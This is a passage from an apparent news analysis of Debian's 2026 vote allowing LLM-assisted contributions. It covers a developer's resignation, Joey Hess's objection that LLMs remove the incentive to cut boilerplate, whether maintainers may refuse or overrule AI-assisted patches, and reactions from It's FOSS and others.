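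Nussbaum added that Debian had a lot of work to do to accommodate the "very large minority" who would have preferred to ban or discourage AI. Developers could start with a separate position statement on the concerns he listed, and it would need only a simple majority. Choice 2, which most voters found acceptable, had opened with such a list, so a similar statement might well pass. It would please people who wanted Debian to take a public stand, but it wouldn't help a maintainer who doesn't want to receive LLM-written patches.

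### A resignation

Antoine Le Gonidec, who had seconded choices 1, 3 and 7, asked to leave the project at 06:29 on 29 August. His page in Debian's membership records, *Antoine Le Gonidec* (2026), shows that the project approved the request less than five hours later. He became an emeritus developer, the status Debian gives to members who retire.

He first explained his decision on a private mailing list, then published the message because he wanted people to know the consequences of the vote. He called choice 5 the most pro-LLM option on the ballot and described LLMs as "fascist-backed technology". He argued that neutrality towards fascism was active collaboration. He did not expect any other developer to follow him.

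Le Gonidec's description of choice 5 is defensible, since that choice required less of contributors than choices 2 and 4. His argument about neutrality is a harsher version of Matthew Vernon's complaint that AI companies make everyone complicit. Supporters of choice 5 could answer that the text doesn't require anyone to use an LLM. That wouldn't have satisfied Le Gonidec, because he no longer wanted people to see him as part of a project that allowed LLM use.

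His departure doesn't show whether Debian lost more people by allowing LLM-assisted contributions than it would have by banning them. A ban might instead have driven away members who use LLMs, as Raphaël Hertzog had feared. Resignations may also undercount the loss, because volunteers unhappy with the result can stop uploading packages without telling anyone.

### Joey Hess on boilerplate

Joey Hess had left Debian 12 years earlier, after 18 years as a developer. He wrote a post about the vote before he knew the result and published it afterwards. He said in it that he would be leaving soon if he were still a member.

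Hess created debhelper and used its history to explain his main objection to LLMs. When he joined, Debian's build scripts were long and repetitive, and packagers often copied one from another package and changed it until it worked. Debhelper first replaced the repetitive parts with standard commands, then made most of those commands unnecessary, leaving only three lines. Hess considered even those unnecessary, but he couldn't remove them because of what he called a legalistic reading of a policy document.

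He feared that LLMs would remove the incentive for this kind of work. If he'd had an LLM thirty years ago, he might have used it to generate the long scripts and never written debhelper. Debian would then have kept its complicated scripts and would be less likely to reform policies that waste people's time.

This objection applies even if LLMs make no mistakes. Suppose an LLM writes a correct 80-line build script for each of 1,000 packages. Every packager saves time, but if Debian later changes how it builds software, someone has to update 1,000 scripts. If the packages use debhelper instead, its maintainers can often make the change once, and the packages pick it up when Debian rebuilds them.

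But LLMs also make large reforms easier. An agent could convert old scripts to use debhelper, a repetitive job like the kernel patches that Theodore Ts'o described. Whether Hess's fear comes true depends partly on what developers ask the tools to do. His example of the last three lines is harder to answer, because the obstacle was getting people to agree to a policy change, and an LLM can't do that for them.

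Hess was also worried about programs with many dependencies. A modern program may need hundreds of small libraries, each of which Debian would normally package separately. He wrote that Guix, a newer distribution, can import such libraries automatically from the repositories of a dozen programming languages, and that the results are generally good enough to include. Debian's policies make this difficult. He thought some developers might use LLMs to get through the work instead, which would make Debian dependent on proprietary software and give its volunteers even duller tasks. Open-weight models could reduce that dependence, but people would still have to check hundreds of generated packages.

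### Whether a maintainer can refuse AI-assisted work

Hess noted that individuals would still decide what to do and what to accept. But choice 5 doesn't say whether a maintainer may refuse a patch because an LLM helped to write it. Choices 3 and 6 would both have explicitly allowed such refusals.

Debian's ordinary rules suggest that a maintainer can refuse LLM-assisted contributions. Under the constitution, nobody has to do work for the project, and that includes reviewing patches. Maintainers already turn down changes they consider too large or too hard to maintain. Choice 5 sets out what Debian expects of contributors, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will accept their work.

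The text probably leaves maintainers their usual discretion to refuse LLM-assisted patches. Its conclusion says generative AI is not "subject to special rules" beyond Debian's existing standards, and a contributor whose patch was refused could cite this against a maintainer's ban, which is arguably a special rule. But the sentence probably describes the standards of the project as a whole. If Haber had meant to limit maintainers' discretion, he would probably have said so, especially as two rival proposals expressly protected it. A maintainer should still present a ban as their own rule, because Debian does not forbid LLM output.

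Requiring disclosure is a little harder to justify, because the project chose only to encourage it. But a maintainer can ask how someone wrote a patch, just as they can ask how someone tested it, and can decline the patch if the contributor won't answer. A maintainer who banned LLM-assisted patches without asking would have to rely on contributors to volunteer that they had used an LLM.

### Who could overrule a refusal

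The Technical Committee needs a three-to-one majority to overrule a developer. If a full committee of eight voted, at least six members would have to side against the developer. In *Why Debian is dying*, a mailing-list discussion from April 2025, a developer who had recently finished a term on the committee explained that it can settle disputes among maintainers and contributors but can't overrule the Project Leader's delegates.

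| Who refuses the work | What its author can do |
|---|---|
| A sponsor | Look for another sponsor |
| A package's maintainer | Ask the Technical Committee to overrule the maintainer |
| Some members of a team, while others want to accept it | Let the team settle it, or ask the committee to decide |
| The FTP team or another delegate | Persuade developers to overrule the decision in a general resolution |

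The committee would be most useful in a dispute about a particular patch. If a maintainer refused the only working fix for a serious bug, the committee could consider whether the package needed that fix, and its members could call the fix sound without commenting on the maintainer's ethics. Because the committee decides technical questions, it would be poorly suited to consider a maintainer's general refusal to work with LLM output for ethical reasons.

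Teams complicate this because several people may have equal authority over a package. If one member wants to ban LLM output and another uses an agent every day, neither can set the rule by calling the package their own work. The committee can decide technical matters where developers' responsibilities overlap, and it needs a three-to-one majority only to overrule someone. It could therefore settle a dispute between two team members more easily than it could overrule a sole maintainer.

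Another developer could also try to get around a refusal through a "non-maintainer upload", Debian's term for a developer uploading a package that isn't theirs. The developer normally publishes the proposed change in the bug tracker first and gives the maintainer time to respond. If someone added an LLM-written fix this way after the maintainer had refused it, the maintainer could replace it in the next upload. The two could keep undoing each other's work until they agreed or somebody took the dispute to the committee.

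A maintainer's ban would be hardest to uphold when a package needs an urgent security fix. If the available patch came from an LLM, the maintainer could write a different one, but users would remain exposed until it was ready. Debian's promise to put its users first gives other developers a good reason to step in if the maintainer takes too long.

A maintainer has less control over bug reports, which arrive through a tracker the whole project shares. They can ask reporters to explain the bug more briefly in their own words, as curl's Daniel Stenberg would prefer. But closing an accurate report because an LLM wrote it doesn't fix the bug. A ban on direct contributions also wouldn't keep LLM output out of the upstream program. To avoid it, the maintainer would have to stay on an old version or give up the package, and somebody else might then take it over.

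### Hertzog's request for a further statement

Two days before voting closed, Hertzog asked that if Debian allowed LLM-assisted contributions, it also state that each maintainer or team was free to forbid them in the parts of Debian they maintained. He hoped that some people who might otherwise quit would stay if they could keep LLMs out of their own "small corner of Debian".

Maintainers probably have most of this freedom already, so the statement would be useful mainly for preventing arguments. It could confirm that a maintainer may require disclosure, discourage other developers from bypassing a ban with a non-maintainer upload, and set out how a team should decide when its members disagree. Choice 3 had gone further on bans by requiring everyone to respect them.

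Separate rules for each maintainer would make some work harder. For example, a contributor using an agent to correct the same outdated setting in 200 packages would have to find out which maintainers accept LLM output, then make the remaining changes by hand. Maintainers could help by putting their rules in a standard place, such as the `README.source` file that Debian packages can already include to explain how to work with their source. Contributors could then read the rules before they started.

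Teams could also choose rules that suit their software. A commenter on Slashdot's report wanted Debian to resist LLM output in programs it writes itself, but minded it less in packaging, where much of the work is small, predictable changes. The team that maintains one of Debian's own programs could adopt that policy without the rest of the project's agreement, much as Tiago Bortoletto Vaz had suggested in 2024.

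This arrangement would suit a maintainer who objects mainly to reviewing LLM output, but it offers less to someone who thinks, as Le Gonidec did, that Debian as a whole should have nothing to do with AI companies.

### What derived distributions receive

A maintainer's ban would carry over to Ubuntu and other distributions that copy the package from Debian, unless they made LLM-written changes of their own. But these distributions can't easily avoid LLM output in the rest of the archive. People who rebuild Debian's source see only the diff, as Pogorelec observed, so they can't filter out packages whose contributors used an LLM.

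Devuan split from Debian in 2014 because its founders wanted a distribution without systemd. They could find out which packages depended on systemd and change them. A group that wanted a Debian without LLM-assisted packaging couldn't identify the affected packages in the same way. It would have to trust Debian's maintainers to answer questions about their work, or start from a Debian version that predates the tools and write its own security fixes.

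### Reaction outside Debian

The Linux news site It's FOSS reported a divided response. Its founder, Abhishek Prakash, described angry replies to the news on the site's X account. Some people invented names such as "Slopian", and others talked of switching to BSD, a separate family of operating systems. These replies are poor evidence of how many Debian users will leave.

In It's FOSS's *Debian AI Vote has Divided the Community*, Prakash predicted that the decision would set a precedent and might lead more projects to accept AI. Debian's size makes this somewhat more plausible, and other volunteer projects may copy its text because it is short and requires little. But three large projects, Fedora, LLVM and the Linux kernel, had already allowed AI-assisted contributions. Prakash mentioned that Oracle, by contrast, doesn't allow AI-generated contributions to OpenJDK, the open source version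 of the Java platform.

He also expected projects that refuse AI to run short of contributors, because young programmers would grow up relying on it. He compared this with the Linux kernel's growing use of Rust, which he thought would attract younger developers who are less comfortable with C. The comparison supports making a project accessible to newcomers, but programmers who prefer Rust to C still have to understand the code they write. Simon Richter worried that Debian's future members might not understand theirs if they relied on an LLM. Prakash partly agreed, since he wanted programmers to stay in charge of the AI and able to steer it away from poor code.
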